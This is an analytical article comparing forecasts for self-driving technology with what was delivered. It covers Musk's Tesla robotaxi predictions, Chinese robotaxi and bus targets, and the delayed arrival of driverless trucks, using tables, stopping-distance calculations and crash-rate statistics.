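In April 2019, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that in 2020, "for sure", Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road. In October 2020, the month Waymo opened driverless rides to the public, Tesla gave a small group of customers a test version of Full Self-Driving, which despite its name was a Level 2 system.

Almost every year since 2013, Musk has predicted when self-driving would arrive, and no other carmaker or robotaxi company has produced such a long series of forecasts. With a series, we can check whether the promised event got any closer as the years passed, which we can't do with a single missed date.

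### The moving date

The table lists the main forecasts. Each forecast's horizon is the number of months from the month Musk made it to the last month in which it could have come true.

| Made | Forecast | Due | Horizon (months) | Position at the due date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2015 | Complete autonomy | Dec 2017 | 24 | Level 2 |
| Oct 2016 | Los Angeles to New York without touching the controls | Dec 2017 | 14 | No such drive |
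| Feb 2018 | The same drive | Aug 2018 | 6 | No such drive |
| Apr 2019 | Over a million robotaxis | Dec 2020 | 20 | None |
| Jul 2020 | Basic functions of Level 5 | Dec 2020 | 5 | Level 2, in testing |
| Jan 2021 | More reliable than a human driver | Dec 2021 | 11 | Level 2 |
| Apr 2022 | Cameras and software as capable as a human | Dec 2022 | 8 | Level 2 |
| May 2023 | Full autonomy | Dec 2023 | 7 | Level 2 |
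| Oct 2024 | Unsupervised driving in Texas and California | Dec 2025 | 14 | Robotaxis in both, with staff aboard |
| Jan 2025 | Paid unsupervised rides in Austin | Jun 2025 | 5 | Paid rides, with staff aboard |
| Jul 2025 | Robotaxis for about half the US population | Dec 2025 | 5 | Two metropolitan areas, with staff aboard |

Musk's early forecasts allowed more time than his later ones. In October 2015 he thought full autonomy was about three years away. Two months later he told Korosec in a Fortune interview that it was about two, and in spring 2017 he still said that drivers would be able to sleep at the wheel in two years. From 2018 onwards, he predicted dates in the same calendar year or the next. Every year from 2019 to 2023, he said that some version of self-driving would be ready by the end of that year.

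Between Musk's forecasts of December 2015 and May 2023, 89 months passed and his predicted date for full autonomy moved 72 months later. The predicted wait therefore shrank by only 17 months, whereas it would have shrunk by 89 if he had kept to one date. Part of the 17-month reduction comes from his wording, since "this year" means eleven months in January and five in July. There was little more reason to believe "this year" in 2023 than in 2019.

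What Musk promised also varied. In 2019 he promised a car that was "feature complete", and in 2020 the "basic functionality" of Level 5. Both phrases can describe a car that attempts every part of a trip and often gets something wrong. Musk himself had said in 2017 that nobody would be comfortable sleeping in a car that crashed one time in a thousand. By March 2021 Tesla had told California's Department of Motor Vehicles that Full Self-Driving was not capable of autonomous driving, though it could argue that the October 2020 software had the basic functions.

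Musk often added that regulators might cause delays. In June 2016 he called autonomous driving "basically solved" and expected regulators to take at least a year longer than the engineers. Regulation explains little of the delay in Texas. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* includes Texas among the states where companies face fewer restrictions on deploying such cars. Musk also admitted to being optimistic about timing. In 2024 a judge dismissed an investors' lawsuit over the forecasts.

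### Why a million cars were to arrive at once

Waymo's cars carry lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and Waymo adds service areas one by one. Tesla bet that cameras and neural networks (programs that learn from examples) could drive a car without lidar or a fixed service area. The networks turn the camera pictures into steering and braking. If they learned to drive in general, not just on particular streets, Tesla would have no technical reason to stop at a city boundary. In April 2025, Musk told investors that once the system worked in a few American cities, "we can make it work anywhere in America", Fortune reported.

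Tesla also expected its customers to supply the fleet. It fitted its self-driving computer to every car it built, whether or not the buyer had ordered the software, according to Fortune (2025). The plan was for owners to send their cars out to earn money when they weren't using them. In 2019 Musk estimated the owner's cost at under 20 cents a mile, compared with $2 to $3 for a ride with a human driver.

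Together, these assumptions imply that Tesla would have almost no robotaxis until the software was good enough, and then a huge number within weeks, because it could send the finished software to cars that people already owned. Musk still expected this in October 2025, when he said on the earnings call transcribed in CapEdge's *TSLA* that millions of cars would become self-driving with a software update and that the effect would be "like a shock wave".

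The same reasoning helps explain why Tesla had no robotaxis in 2020. A company with a geofence can begin on the easiest streets it can find, but a system that is supposed to work everywhere has to handle the hardest streets before its maker can remove the human, even if it is already good enough for a suburb of Phoenix.

Tesla eventually launched robotaxis by giving up part of its original plan. They run inside geofences, which Tesla has opened one metropolitan area at a time. Musk described the first robotaxis as unmodified cars from the factory, but Notebookcheck reported that they ran a separate branch of the software. The Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, uses a modified computer that customers' cars don't have. Tesla has still kept to cameras, and it now runs driverless cars without lidar in several cities, all in Texas and Florida, where snow is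 rare.

### Austin and after

Musk's forecasts became more accurate when he made them narrower. In January 2025 he promised paid, unsupervised rides in Austin by June (transcript in Fortune, 2025). The service opened on time, on 22 June, with about a dozen cars carrying invited passengers. But the rides were still supervised by a safety monitor in each car's front passenger seat, who could press a button to make an emergency stop.

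Tesla first offered rides without safety monitors on 22 January 2026, seven months late. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said that only "a few" of the cars would run this way, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026). Seth Goldstein, a Morningstar analyst, came close to predicting this when he told Fortune (2024) that Tesla might manage a small paid service in 2025 but probably not an extensive one.

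Expansion was slower than Musk forecast, even when the deadline was near. In July 2025 he expected to reach about half the US population by December. By October the goal was 8 to 10 metropolitan areas by year-end, including some in Nevada, Florida and Arizona, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). Tesla ended the year in two areas, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, where about 3% of Americans live. It made the October forecast ten weeks before the deadline and reached eight areas more than ten months after it.

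Tesla's driverless service opened in Dallas and Houston in April 2026, in Miami, Orlando and Tampa in July, and in Fort Worth and San Antonio in November. In January, Tesla had planned to add seven areas in the first half of the year, but it added only two in that time. Fortune (2026) reported the plan as seven new areas "in 2026", a target Tesla met on 9 November. Tesla's Bay Area service still has a safety driver in every car.

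On 3 September 2026, Tesla began paid service in Austin with dozens of Cybercabs, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *Tesla Launches Steering Wheel-Free Cybercabs in Austin* (2026). The same day, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an audit into how Tesla had certified that the car met federal standards. Cybercab rides began in Dallas in November.

In April 2025, Musk said the "acid test" was whether an owner could fall asleep in the car and wake up at the destination. He expected owners in many American cities to be able to do so by that December, having earlier set the same test for about 2019. The software Tesla's customers can buy, now called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), is still Level 2. It had 1.74 million active subscriptions in the third quarter of 2026, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026).

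### Miles, cars and crashes

Tesla's driverless mileage was tiny until the summer of 2026 and then grew quickly. The company reported a total of 380,000 miles in July (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). It announced a million on 3 September and, in its third-quarter results, reported nearly two million by the end of that month. On 2 December Tesla announced ten million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari could not establish whether that included miles with a human supervisor. Waymo had passed 200 million miles by August.

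The size of Tesla's fleet is also uncertain. On 4 December the Texas register of automated vehicles listed 1,958 Teslas, including 1,224 Cybercabs. Registration permits Tesla to run a car without a driver, but a registered car may not have started carrying passengers (IT之家, *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半*, 2026). In late November, riders had logged only 518 of the 1,107 Cybercabs then registered (Hale, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*, 2026), though some of the rest may have been in service. Robotaxi Tracker, a website that relies partly on such sightings, puts the whole fleet at just over 1,300. Even the register's count is about 0.2% of the million robotaxis that Musk forecast for 2020.

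The early crash figures for Tesla's robotaxis look poor. Tesla reported 14 crashes to NHTSA in about eight months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Using an estimate of 800,000 miles driven, Fortune (2026) calculated one crash every 57,000 miles. Human drivers in the United States average one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, or an estimated one every 200,000 miles if unreported crashes are included, according to TechSpot.

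Bad luck alone would not explain such a gap. With 14 crashes, the 95% range for the true rate is about one every 34,000 to 105,000 miles. The two rates aren't quite comparable, though, because the human average includes long motorway journeys, where crashes are rarer per mile, and Tesla's count includes minor bumps. On the other hand, for nearly all of their miles in that period, Tesla's cars carried a monitor, who may have prevented some crashes. Tesla had also heavily redacted its reports, so outsiders often couldn't tell who was at fault. David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, quoted by Fortune (2026), wrote that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was more likely to end in a crash than the same trip with a human driver.

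Tesla published its first robotaxi safety report in October 2026. An automatically generated summary, DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), reports no injuries and no airbag deployments over 4.99 million kilometres (3.1 million miles), compared with about nine injury crashes and four airbag deployments expected for human drivers. If four deployments were the right expectation, there would be only about a 2% chance of seeing none. That is encouraging, but Tesla chose the comparison and the mileage is still small.

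In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a critic who writes as Motorhead (2026) found in NHTSA's latest reports that robotaxi crashes were rising faster than miles driven. This is compatible with Tesla's findings, because Tesla's figures cover serious crashes and NHTSA's include minor ones. Motorhead also counted five interventions by remote operators and questioned whether the service is Level 4. The answer depends on whether the operators only advised the cars or took over the driving.

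### Forecasts due by the end of 2026

Several of Musk's forecasts expire on 31 December 2026. In January he expected fully autonomous Teslas in "somewhere between a quarter and half of the United States" by then, with service in dozens of major cities, if regulators agreed. The eight areas have about a tenth of the country's population, and most of the geofences cover only part of the area. That forecast will almost certainly fail, as will his April 2025 prediction of millions of fully autonomous Teslas in the second half of 2026.

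Tesla has in effect withdrawn another date. In July 2025 Musk said that owners would be able to add their cars to the robotaxi fleet in 2026 (Mathews, 2025, *Elon Musk says Tesla will start adding vehicles it doesn’t directly own*). Tesla now aims to admit the first customer-owned Model Ys in the second quarter of 2027 (Mehrotra, 2026, *Tesla will let you add your Model Y to its Robotaxi fleet*). It set that date in October 2026, with a horizon of eight months.

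Two smaller forecasts could still come true. Tesla plans to start Cybercab rides in Miami on 10 December. Hogan reports in *'End Of The Year': Tesla Says Cybercab Customer Deliveries Will Begin Soon* that Lars Moravy, Tesla's vice president of engineering, said on a call in October that the company was trying to deliver the first Cybercabs to customers by the end of the year. Musk said on the same call that Tesla would keep the great majority of them for its own fleet.

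## How did Chinese robotaxi and bus dates fare?

In 2015 Wang Jin, who ran the self-driving division of the Chinese search company Baidu, said that Baidu would be selling driverless cars to Chinese consumers by 2020, according to a later Gizmodo article. In April 2016 Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said the company planned to produce driverless cars by 2020, according to *China's Baidu eyes driverless car production by 2020* (2016). Baidu had no driverless car on sale to consumers in 2020 and still has none. It came closest with Jiyue, a brand it set up with the carmaker Geely. Jiyue began selling Level 2 cars in late 2023 and collapsed a year later.

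Wang knew that the early prototypes were far too expensive to sell. In December 2015 Baidu tested two converted BMWs priced at 400,000 to 700,000 yuan ($62,000 to $108,000), and the lidar on each cost another 700,000 yuan, according to China Daily (2016). He said the price of lidar would have to fall substantially. So Baidu needed finished driving software and much cheaper lidar within five years.

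Two other Baidu forecasts were, or may have been, about lower levels of automation. Wang predicted that about 80% of new cars worldwide would have self-driving technology within ten years (Meng, 2016, *Let's play Chinese checkers in driverless cars*). As of March 2026, that was false if he meant cars that need no driver, and closer to true if he meant Level 2. Baidu also expected Level 3 cars built by Chery to be on sale in China by 2020, according to Carsales. Chinese regulators approved their first two Level 3 models in December 2025, and neither was made by Chery.

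In March 2018 Li said that self-driving cars would be on China's roads "within three to five years". A week earlier, the country's information technology minister had said it would take eight to ten years because of security constraints, according to *China to see driverless cars in '3-5 years'* (2018). In August 2022 Baidu won permission to charge for rides with no employee aboard in one district of Wuhan and one of Chongqing. It started with five cars in each city and ran them only in the daytime. Li was right, and the minister too pessimistic, if this limited service counts as having self-driving cars on the roads. If they meant cars that people could buy, Li was wrong, and the minister's forecast runs until 2028.

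### A Level 4 bus in volume production

On 4 July 2018 Baidu announced "volume production" of the Apolong, which it called China's first "L4 fully autonomous bus" (Baidu, 2018). The bus had 14 seats and no steering wheel, pedals or driver's seat. DW's *Baidu starts Apolong bus mass production* (2018) reported that Li called 2018 the first year of commercialisation for autonomous driving in China.

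Baidu announced "volume production" when it completed the hundredth vehicle, according to CILT(UK)'s *Baidu's self-drive buses enter 'mass production'* (2018). A large car factory can build 100 vehicles in a few hours, so the announcement could be accurate without being much evidence that driverless cars were close.

The "Level 4" label applied only within the bus's operating domain. Baidu intended the Apolong for enclosed places such as airports and tourist sites, which are an easy domain. Shuttles of this kind usually follow a fixed route at about 20 km/h (12 mph), so they can deal with almost any difficulty by stopping. A taxi can't do this as safely, because stopping in a lane of fast traffic is dangerous. Operators also commonly kept an attendant aboard such shuttles, which Level 4 allows.

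Baidu planned to put the buses into commercial operation in Beijing, Shenzhen, Wuhan and other cities, and New Atlas gave 2019 as the date of a global launch. As part of that launch, King Long, which built the Apolong, was to export only ten of them to Japan in early 2019, according to AutoTechInsight's *Baidu partners with King Long, SoftBank to launch autonomous bus services*.

Even at airports, it took years to remove the safety operator from buses. WeRide, a robotaxi developer based in Guangzhou, now runs a minibus at Zurich airport with no safety operator aboard, eight years after the hundredth Apolong was built. WeRide's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026) describes it as one of the first fully driverless bus services in Europe.

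### Apollo Go's cities

Baidu made much more progress with robotaxis than with buses. According to Business Standard, its robotaxi service, Apollo Go, began charging for rides on open roads in 2021, at first with employees in the cars. That November, Baidu set a target of operating in 65 cities by 2025 and 100 by 2030.

By October 2026, ten months after the deadline, Apollo Go had reached 30 cities (杨, *百度Q3财报*, 2026), less than half the target. That total includes places where Baidu only tests. In London, for example, safety staff still ride in the cars, and Baidu and Lyft hope to open the service to the public in 2027 if regulators agree (EconoTimes, *Lyft and Baidu Target 2027 for Apollo Go Robotaxi Rides in London*, 2026).

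Apollo Go grew quickly where it did run. It gave 287,000 rides in the second quarter of 2022. Baidu told the Hong Kong stock exchange that the service gave 3.4 million rides with no staff aboard in the last quarter of 2025, and more than 300,000 in its busiest week. Baidu also launched a fully driverless commercial service in Dubai, where Uber customers can book the cars in the Jumeirah and Umm Suqeim districts, according to *No driver, no problem?* (Gokulan, 2026).

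Apollo Go's ridership then seems to have fallen. Baidu had counted more than 20 million rides in total by February 2026, and Quartr's *Baidu (BIDU) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026) gives more than 23 million by August. At the pace of late 2025, Apollo Go would have added nearly seven million in those six months. Because both totals are rounded, the increase could be anywhere between two and four million, but even four million would be a sharp slowdown. Baidu's second-quarter results included distances but no ride count. By August its cars had driven over 240 million kilometres (about 150 million miles) without a human driver aboard, according to Baidu (2026), compared with more than 200 million miles for Waymo.

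### Pony.ai, WeRide, AutoX and Didi

Two former Baidu engineers founded Pony.ai in 2016 to develop Level 4 software, and it started a robotaxi pilot in Guangzhou in 2018. For years it made most of its money from automated trucks and from licensing its technology, and for a time it also tried to sell driver assistance to carmakers. In 2022 its chief executive, Peng Jun, told staff that the first goal was to "survive". Robotaxi revenue fell from $9.0 million in 2022 to $7.3 million in 2024, when it was less than a tenth of the company's total revenue, according to Huxiu's *小马智行：Robotaxi放量，能否持续增长？* (2026).

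Pony.ai is now in a much stronger position. It had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September 2026, and they brought in about $18 million that quarter, according to Pony AI's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). All three of its current vehicle models carry paying passengers without a safety monitor. Its service area in Guangzhou covers more than 1,000 square kilometres, nearly nine times the area of San Francisco. It began rides in Zagreb, its first European city, in April and removed the safety operator in September, though only for invited passengers.

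The company's forecasts are also closer to its current operations than Baidu's were in 2015. It expects to have 3,500 robotaxis and a presence in 20 cities by the end of 2026. It needed 732 more cars in the last three months of the year, which is plausible for a company that already has several models in production.

WeRide had more than 2,300 robotaxis at the end of October, about 600 of them in the Middle East. It offers rides in Abu Dhabi, Dubai, the canton of Zurich and Singapore, according to 凤凰网's *文远知行2026年第三季度收入增长88%，为何经调整亏损扩大了22%？* (2026). Over 90% of its robotaxi revenue comes from abroad. In Guangzhou, each car averages 21 trips a day, less than half the 50 that Waymo's 2018 forecast assumed. WeRide says the operation there now covers its costs per vehicle, but it has published no figures to support this.

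One of WeRide's forecasts is nearly due. The company plans to open Spain's first commercial robotaxi service in Madrid by the end of 2026 (Monika, 2026, *WeRide targets Madrid Robotaxi service launch by end-2026*). Spain did not license WeRide's cars for testing until September, when the company was just starting to map the area. A launch with safety monitors is possible by the deadline, but a driverless one is unlikely.

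AutoX was briefly ahead of the other Chinese companies. In January 2021 it began offering the public rides with nobody at the wheel in the Pingshan district of Shenzhen, three months after Waymo did so in Phoenix. It later abandoned robotaxis in China and re-emerged in 2025 as Tensor, a Californian company planning to sell self-driving cars to private buyers.

Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company, made the biggest forecast. In June 2020 Meng Xing, an executive in its self-driving unit, said that Didi would operate more than a million self-driving vehicles by 2030. Musk had forecast the same number, but with a deadline ten years earlier. Didi's target still looks far out of reach, since Pony.ai and WeRide together have only about 5,000 robotaxis.

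### Official targets

The Chinese government was more cautious than the companies. In February 2020, eleven government bodies aimed to produce Level 3 cars at scale and bring Level 4 to market "in specific environments" by 2025. The Level 4 goal was met, as paying passengers were by then riding in geofenced driverless taxis in several cities. But regulators had approved only two Level 3 models by the end of 2025, both for limited trials, so the goal of producing them at scale was missed.

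Later in 2020 the China Society of Automotive Engineers, which advises the government, published targets for Levels 2 and 3 together to make up more than half of new car sales by 2025 and for Level 4 to make up a fifth by 2030. China met the first target almost entirely with Level 2 cars, so meeting it required no driverless cars. The second is much harder, because China buys about 30 million vehicles a year and a fifth of that is six million, while robotaxi companies there still add cars by the thousand.

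### Freezes on new permits

Chinese robotaxi companies need permission from each city, and national regulators can stop all of them at once. In 2024, people in Wuhan protested against Apollo Go because they feared for taxi drivers' jobs. Regulators froze approvals late that year and resumed them in early 2025, according to a Bloomberg report in The Star, *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026).

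A technical failure caused the second freeze. On 31 March 2026 at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go cars stopped in the streets of Wuhan, some with passengers inside, and police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Unlike human drivers, cars that depend on shared software can all fail at once. Local authorities suspended Baidu's service in the city, and in April regulators stopped issuing new permits nationwide. Companies could not add robotaxis, start new tests or enter new cities, even if their own cars had worked normally.

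Regulators finished a safety review in late June and then resumed issuing permits in some cities, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). Apollo Go's suspension in Wuhan, one of its main cities, probably accounts for much of the fall in its rides.

### The lags compared

| Forecast | Due | What happened | Lag by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
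| Baidu sells driverless cars to consumers (2015) | 2020 | None on sale | Almost 6 years, still open |
| Baidu and Chery sell Level 3 cars | 2020 | None on sale by the end of 2025 | At least 5 years |
| Self-driving cars on China's roads (Li, 2018) | 2021–23 | Paid driverless taxis in parts of two cities, August 2022 | None, on a lenient reading |
| Apollo Go in 65 cities (2021) | 2025 | 30 cities, some only for testing | 11 months, still open |
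| Level 4 in specific environments (government, 2020) | 2025 | Driverless taxis in several cities | None |
| Pony.ai has 3,500 robotaxis | End of 2026 | 2,768 in September | Not yet due |
| Didi runs a million self-driving vehicles (2020) | 2030 | Far off | Not yet due |

Baidu began paid driverless rides 22 months after Waymo opened its own to the public. Chinese and American companies were about equally late with self-driving cars for private buyers. Companies in both countries promised them for around 2020, and none had delivered by late 2026.

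Permits explain some of this record. In Guangzhou, Pony.ai had to run the city centre and the Nansha district as two separate services, and joined them after getting a new licence in April 2026. The freezes also delayed expansion by months. But the first freeze came in late 2024, so it cannot explain why Baidu had no driverless car to sell in 2020. Apollo Go was still putting employees in its taxis in 2021, so regulators were not holding back a finished product.

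Cost explains the absence of private self-driving cars better than it explains the delay in robotaxis. In July 2022 Baidu unveiled a robotaxi, the RT6, that it said would cost 250,000 yuan, little more than a third of what a single lidar had cost in 2015. Baidu began its first fully driverless paid rides the following month with an older, more expensive model, so it had not needed the cheaper car to start. Cheaper cars matter more for expanding a service. Pony.ai cut the cost of its driving equipment by 70% between generations, and Huxiu reports that Pony.ai's cars in Guangzhou and Shenzhen now earn more than they cost to run, excluding research and the expense of opening new cities. Both Pony.ai and WeRide still lose money overall.

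AutoX's failure did not stop its competitors from running driverless taxis. Baidu had the money to continue but reached fewer than half of the 65 cities it had targeted. It set that target after it had begun selling rides, with far more evidence than Wang had in 2015, and still badly overestimated how fast a working service could spread.

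## Why were driverless trucks late?

Many engineers and investors expected driverless trucks to arrive before driverless taxis. A motorway has no cyclists, traffic lights or oncoming cars, and a truck that shuttles between two warehouses needs a map of one road rather than a whole city. A truck could work day and night on one busy freight route, while a taxi confined to one road would attract few passengers. Paxton (2026) writes in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* that the task looked well defined and that the industry struggled to hire drivers because the hours were long and the work was hard.

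The savings also looked large. The American Transportation Research Institute calculated that a driver's wages and benefits made up about 97 cents of the $2.27 per-mile cost of running a truck in 2023. American law limits a driver to 11 hours at the wheel between ten-hour breaks. The roughly 1,000-mile trip from Fort Worth to Phoenix takes more than 15 hours at 65 mph, so a lone driver has to stop overnight, while a driverless truck could keep going.

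### The dates

Former Google engineers founded Otto in January 2016, and Uber bought it that August. In a one-off demonstration in October, an Otto truck with a police escort carried beer 120 miles down a Colorado motorway while its driver sat in the sleeper berth. A few months later, MIT Technology Review estimated that self-driving trucks would be available in five to ten years, or between 2022 and 2027. Uber closed its truck project in July 2018, more than two years before it sold its car unit.

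Other developers chose dates near the start of that range. In 2020 TuSimple agreed with the truck maker Navistar to produce Level 4 trucks by 2024. Embark planned to haul freight without drivers across the southern United States in 2024. Aurora, whose chief executive, Chris Urmson, had led Google's self-driving project, told investors in 2021 that it would launch driverless trucks in late 2023. Kodiak, which an Otto co-founder started in 2018, said in January 2024 that it would run trucks without drivers between Dallas and Houston that year.

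These plans raised fears of job losses. In September 2016 the Los Angeles Times warned that robots could replace 1.7 million American truckers within a decade. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental research body, estimated in 2017 that up to 4.4 million of 6.4 million professional driving jobs in the United States and Europe could be redundant by 2030. The decade in the newspaper's warning is now over, and the United States had about 2.2 million heavy-truck drivers in 2024, up from 1.9 million in 2016.

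### How far ahead a truck has to see

The argument for trucks treated the motorway as easy because little happens there. But a vehicle has to notice a hazard before it reaches the point where it can no longer stop, and for a heavy truck that point is a long way off. The distance is

*d = vt + v² ÷ 2a*

where *v* is the speed, *t* is the delay before the brakes bite and *a* is the rate of braking. A new American tractor-trailer must typically be able to stop from 60 mph within 250 feet, which works out at about 4.7 metres per second squared. The table assumes 4 for a loaded truck on a dry road, to allow for wear, and 2 on a wet one. It assumes 7 for a car and a delay of half a second for every vehicle.

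| Vehicle and road | Speed | Travelled before braking | Travelled while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, dry city street | 25 mph | 6 m | 9 m | 15 m |
| Car, dry motorway | 65 mph | 15 m | 60 m | 75 m |
| Loaded truck, dry motorway | 65 mph | 15 m | 106 m | 120 m |
| Loaded truck, wet motorway | 65 mph | 15 m | 211 m | 226 m |

The truck also travels another 58 metres if the system needs two seconds to identify a dark patch as a shredded tyre rather than a shadow, which brings the wet-road total to 284 metres. The best-known lidar on prototypes in 2016 could detect a car at about 120 metres, but a dark object only at a much shorter distance. A truck that relied on it could barely stop in time on a dry road, even if it recognised every object instantly. Driving more slowly would shorten the stopping distance, but a truck doing 45 mph among cars doing 65 is also a hazard.

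Sensors have since improved greatly. Aurora's newest trucks can detect objects up to a kilometre away, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026), which gives them 34 seconds' notice at 65 mph. But sensing range explains only part of the delay, because Aurora bought a maker of long-range lidar in 2019 and still needed six years to launch.

### Stopping places, crashes and depots

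A robotaxi with a fault can usually pull up at a kerb, but a truck about 70 feet long needs a motorway shoulder. Bridges and roadworks often lack one, and if the truck stops in a lane, other vehicles may run into it at full speed. The truck also needs backup steering and brakes to reach the shoulder after a failure. Ordinary trucks don't have these, so developers had to wait for truck makers to add them or pay for conversions.

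Even a truck that has parked safely may need a human. American rules require the driver of a stopped truck to put out warning triangles within ten minutes. Aurora and Waymo asked to use flashing lights on the cab instead, but regulators refused in December 2024. Someone also has to change a burst tyre. In July 2026, Aurora was still arranging for ordinary breakdown companies to help its trucks (Lockridge, 2026, *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*).

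One crash could also end a company. A loaded 36-tonne truck at 65 mph has about 135 times the kinetic energy of a 1.8-tonne robotaxi at 25 mph. In 2018 a Texas jury ordered Werner, a large trucking company that later became an Aurora customer, to pay nearly $90 million over a crash in which a human was driving its truck. The state's supreme court overturned the award in 2025, but a start-up might not survive seven years of appeals.

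Trucks also have to travel between the motorway, where driving is easy, and the warehouse. Early plans used depots beside the junctions, where human drivers would take over for the last few miles. If each handover costs $80 in local driving and yard work, a trip with two handovers costs an extra $160. Removing the long-distance driver saves about $233 on the 240 miles from Dallas to Houston, which leaves about $73 after the handovers. On a 1,000-mile run, about $810 is left. The short routes that were easiest to start on therefore saved the least money, and those savings still had to pay for the driving system.

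Aurora now tries to avoid handovers by driving to its customers' gates. Most of the places these customers want to reach are within five miles of a highway, according to Quartr's *Aurora Innovation (AUR) Evercore ISI's Autonomous, ADAS & AI Forum summary*, but the roads in between have the junctions and pedestrians that driverless trucks were supposed to avoid.

Weather narrowed the operating domain further. Aurora's finance chief, David Maday, said in the *AUR Q4 2025 Earnings Call* that bad weather had constrained the company's Texas operations roughly 40% of the time in 2025. Waiting out bad weather removes much of a driverless truck's advantage over a human driver, who has to stop to sleep. Aurora has since approved driverless operation in rain, fog and heavy wind.

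### The companies that gave up

Starsky Robotics tried to avoid the depot problem by having people drive its trucks remotely between the warehouse and the motorway. SAE would not count this remote driving as automation. In 2019 the company ran what its founder, Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, called the first fully unmanned truck on a live highway. The company closed in early 2020. In a post quoted in Image Sensors World's *Starsky Post-Mortem* (2020), Seltz-Axmacher complained of the "professorial pace" at which most self-driving teams worked.

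*Starsky Robotics is very open about why their robotruck company died* (Brad Templeton, 2020) summarises Seltz-Axmacher's other reasons: deep learning had not met its hype, venture capitalists wanted the wrong things, trucking was a strange industry and nobody rewarded safety. On the last point, a company that spends a year making a rare failure rarer has nothing new to show investors, while a rival can film another demonstration. Seltz-Axmacher had an interest in blaming the field for his company's failure, but no American competitor put a driverless heavy truck into regular motorway service for another five years.

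TuSimple got further, sending a truck 80 miles from Tucson to Phoenix with nobody aboard in December 2021. Four months later, another of its trucks, with a safety monitor aboard, carried out a steering command that was two and a half minutes old and swerved across a motorway into a concrete barrier. Federal agencies were soon also investigating the company's links with a Chinese start-up. Navistar ended its partnership with TuSimple in December 2022, and a year later TuSimple announced that it was winding down in the United States.

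Embark went public in November 2021 at a valuation of about $5 billion and sold itself in 2023 for $71 million. Its chief executive blamed investors who had lost patience with companies without revenue, and truck makers whose schedules had slipped. Locomation, a Pittsburgh company, had an easier technical goal, in which a human would drive the front truck while a second followed automatically and its driver rested. It planned to begin deliveries in 2022 and closed in early 2023. Waymo stopped most of its trucking work in July 2023 to concentrate on taxis, which were already earning fares. Waymo had plenty of money, so its decision is good evidence that trucks no longer looked like the easier business.

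### Aurora's launch and the observer

Aurora moved its launch from late 2023 to the end of 2024, and then to April 2025, when it planned to start with a single truck, according to Quartr's *Aurora Innovation (AUR) Q3 2024 earnings summary*. On 1 May 2025, it announced that it had launched driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston. Waymo had opened driverless taxi rides to the public more than four years earlier.

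About two weeks later, Aurora put a person back in the driver's seat. Trucking Dive reported that Paccar, which made the trucks, had asked for this because it was concerned about prototype parts. Aurora told Lockridge that the observer did not interact with the truck while it drove itself and could have sat in any seat. If so, the truck still counted as driverless. But outsiders looking into the cab could not tell whether the person was an observer or a safety monitor, and a person in that seat who saw a crash coming would presumably have braked.

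On 22 July 2026 Aurora introduced trucks that need no observer, built by another manufacturer, International. An employee may still ride in the back on some trips to help with breakdowns. Aurora lists ten routes, which appear to be five roads counted once in each direction. They link Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston, Laredo, El Paso and Phoenix. Aurora's trucks had covered nearly 440,000 driverless miles by the end of June. American trucks are involved in a fatal crash roughly once every 60 million miles, so Aurora has not yet driven enough driverless miles to compare its fatal crash rate with that of human drivers.

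Aurora plans to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026. This target is plausible, because its contractor, Roush, expected to be delivering 20 a week by then, and ten weeks at that rate would supply the whole fleet. Aurora also expects its revenue to reach an annual rate of about $80 million by the same date, according to Quartr's *Aurora Innovation (AUR) Investor presentation summary*. That is harder to believe, because quarterly revenue would have to grow tenfold in six months. Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026) reported second-quarter revenue of $2 million and a loss of $270 million.

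### Kodiak and the slower roads

Kodiak went driverless in December 2024, hauling sand for Atlas Energy Solutions in the Permian Basin, a Texas oilfield, rather than driving on the motorway it had named. The trucks there drive slowly on private roads. Kodiak AI (2026) reported 35 of them running with nobody in the cab by the end of June. By the end of September there were 37, and they had done about 58,000 hours of paid work, according to CFi.CN's *Kodiak安全报告更新 2026推IKEA无人高速货运* (2026). Gatik had started in a similarly narrow setting in 2021, running small delivery trucks without drivers over a fixed seven-mile route for Walmart in Arkansas.

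According to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026), Kodiak's motorway trucks still had an observer in September 2026, when the company chose Dallas–Houston for its launch and promised to remove the observer by the end of the year. Kodiak publishes how much it has materially completed of its safety case, the structured argument that its trucks are safe enough. The figure rose from 84% in February to 93% in August and 99% in October. Kodiak decides which items the safety case includes, and the last one may be the hardest. On 1 December, *Inside Kodiak AI's push toward driverless long-haul freight* (Fisher, 2026) still described the launch as approaching.

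So much of this happens in Texas because of regulation. California issued its first permits for testing autonomous heavy trucks only in August 2026, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed (Popa 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). Kodiak now carries produce between Fresno and Los Angeles with a safety driver at the wheel.

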